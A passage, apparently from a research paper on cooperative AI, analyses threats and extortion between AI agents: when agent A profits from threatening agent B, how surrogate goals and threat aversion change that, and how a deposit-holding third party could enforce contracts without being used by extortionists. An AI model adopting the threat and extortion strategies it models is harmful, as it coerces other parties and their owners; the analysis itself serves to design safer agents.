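Of the measures in the table, only refusal can leave B's owner worse off than doing nothing. It is also the only one that B's owner can adopt alone and that stops A from collecting. A surrogate goal does little to make refusal safer, because a threatener that committed itself without looking at B's policy is unlikely to have looked at B's goals.

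Surrogate goals can weaken an aversion to threats. If A counts B's losses at half the weight of its own, it makes an ordinary threat only when B yields more than 7/9 of the time. If B has a surrogate goal, so that a failed threat does not harm B's owner, that threshold falls to 1/2, and A starts to threaten targets it used to spare. An A that is averse to threats as such may not recognise a threat against a surrogate goal as a threat, since A would be burning its own money, which harms nobody else. A developer who wants both measures has to train A to recognise these threats too.

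Surrogate goals help more when the aversion is targeted, because each side may wrongly think the other started a quarrel. If both sides have surrogate goals and accept each other's, a mistaken retaliation burns some money but doesn't otherwise harm their owners.

An agent with a blanket aversion to threats needs a third party most when it makes contracts. Suppose a buyer can gain 4 by not paying, and the seller's agent will neither threaten nor punish. The buyer has no reason to pay unless somebody else enforces the contract. If the buyer first deposits 5 with a third party, which gives the money to the seller after a breach, cheating leaves the buyer 1 worse off without any threat from the seller's agent. But the third party must judge breaches accurately. If it wrongly takes the deposit from one honest buyer in 20, honest buyers lose an average of 0.25 per deal, and some will buy elsewhere.

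The same service could help extortionists. If it enforces every agreement, it will also enforce the deposit that made A's threat credible in the basic game. It could prevent this by requiring the consent of everyone an agreement is meant to pressure, since B would never agree to A's deposit. The contracts in *CoopEval* similarly needed every player's acceptance.
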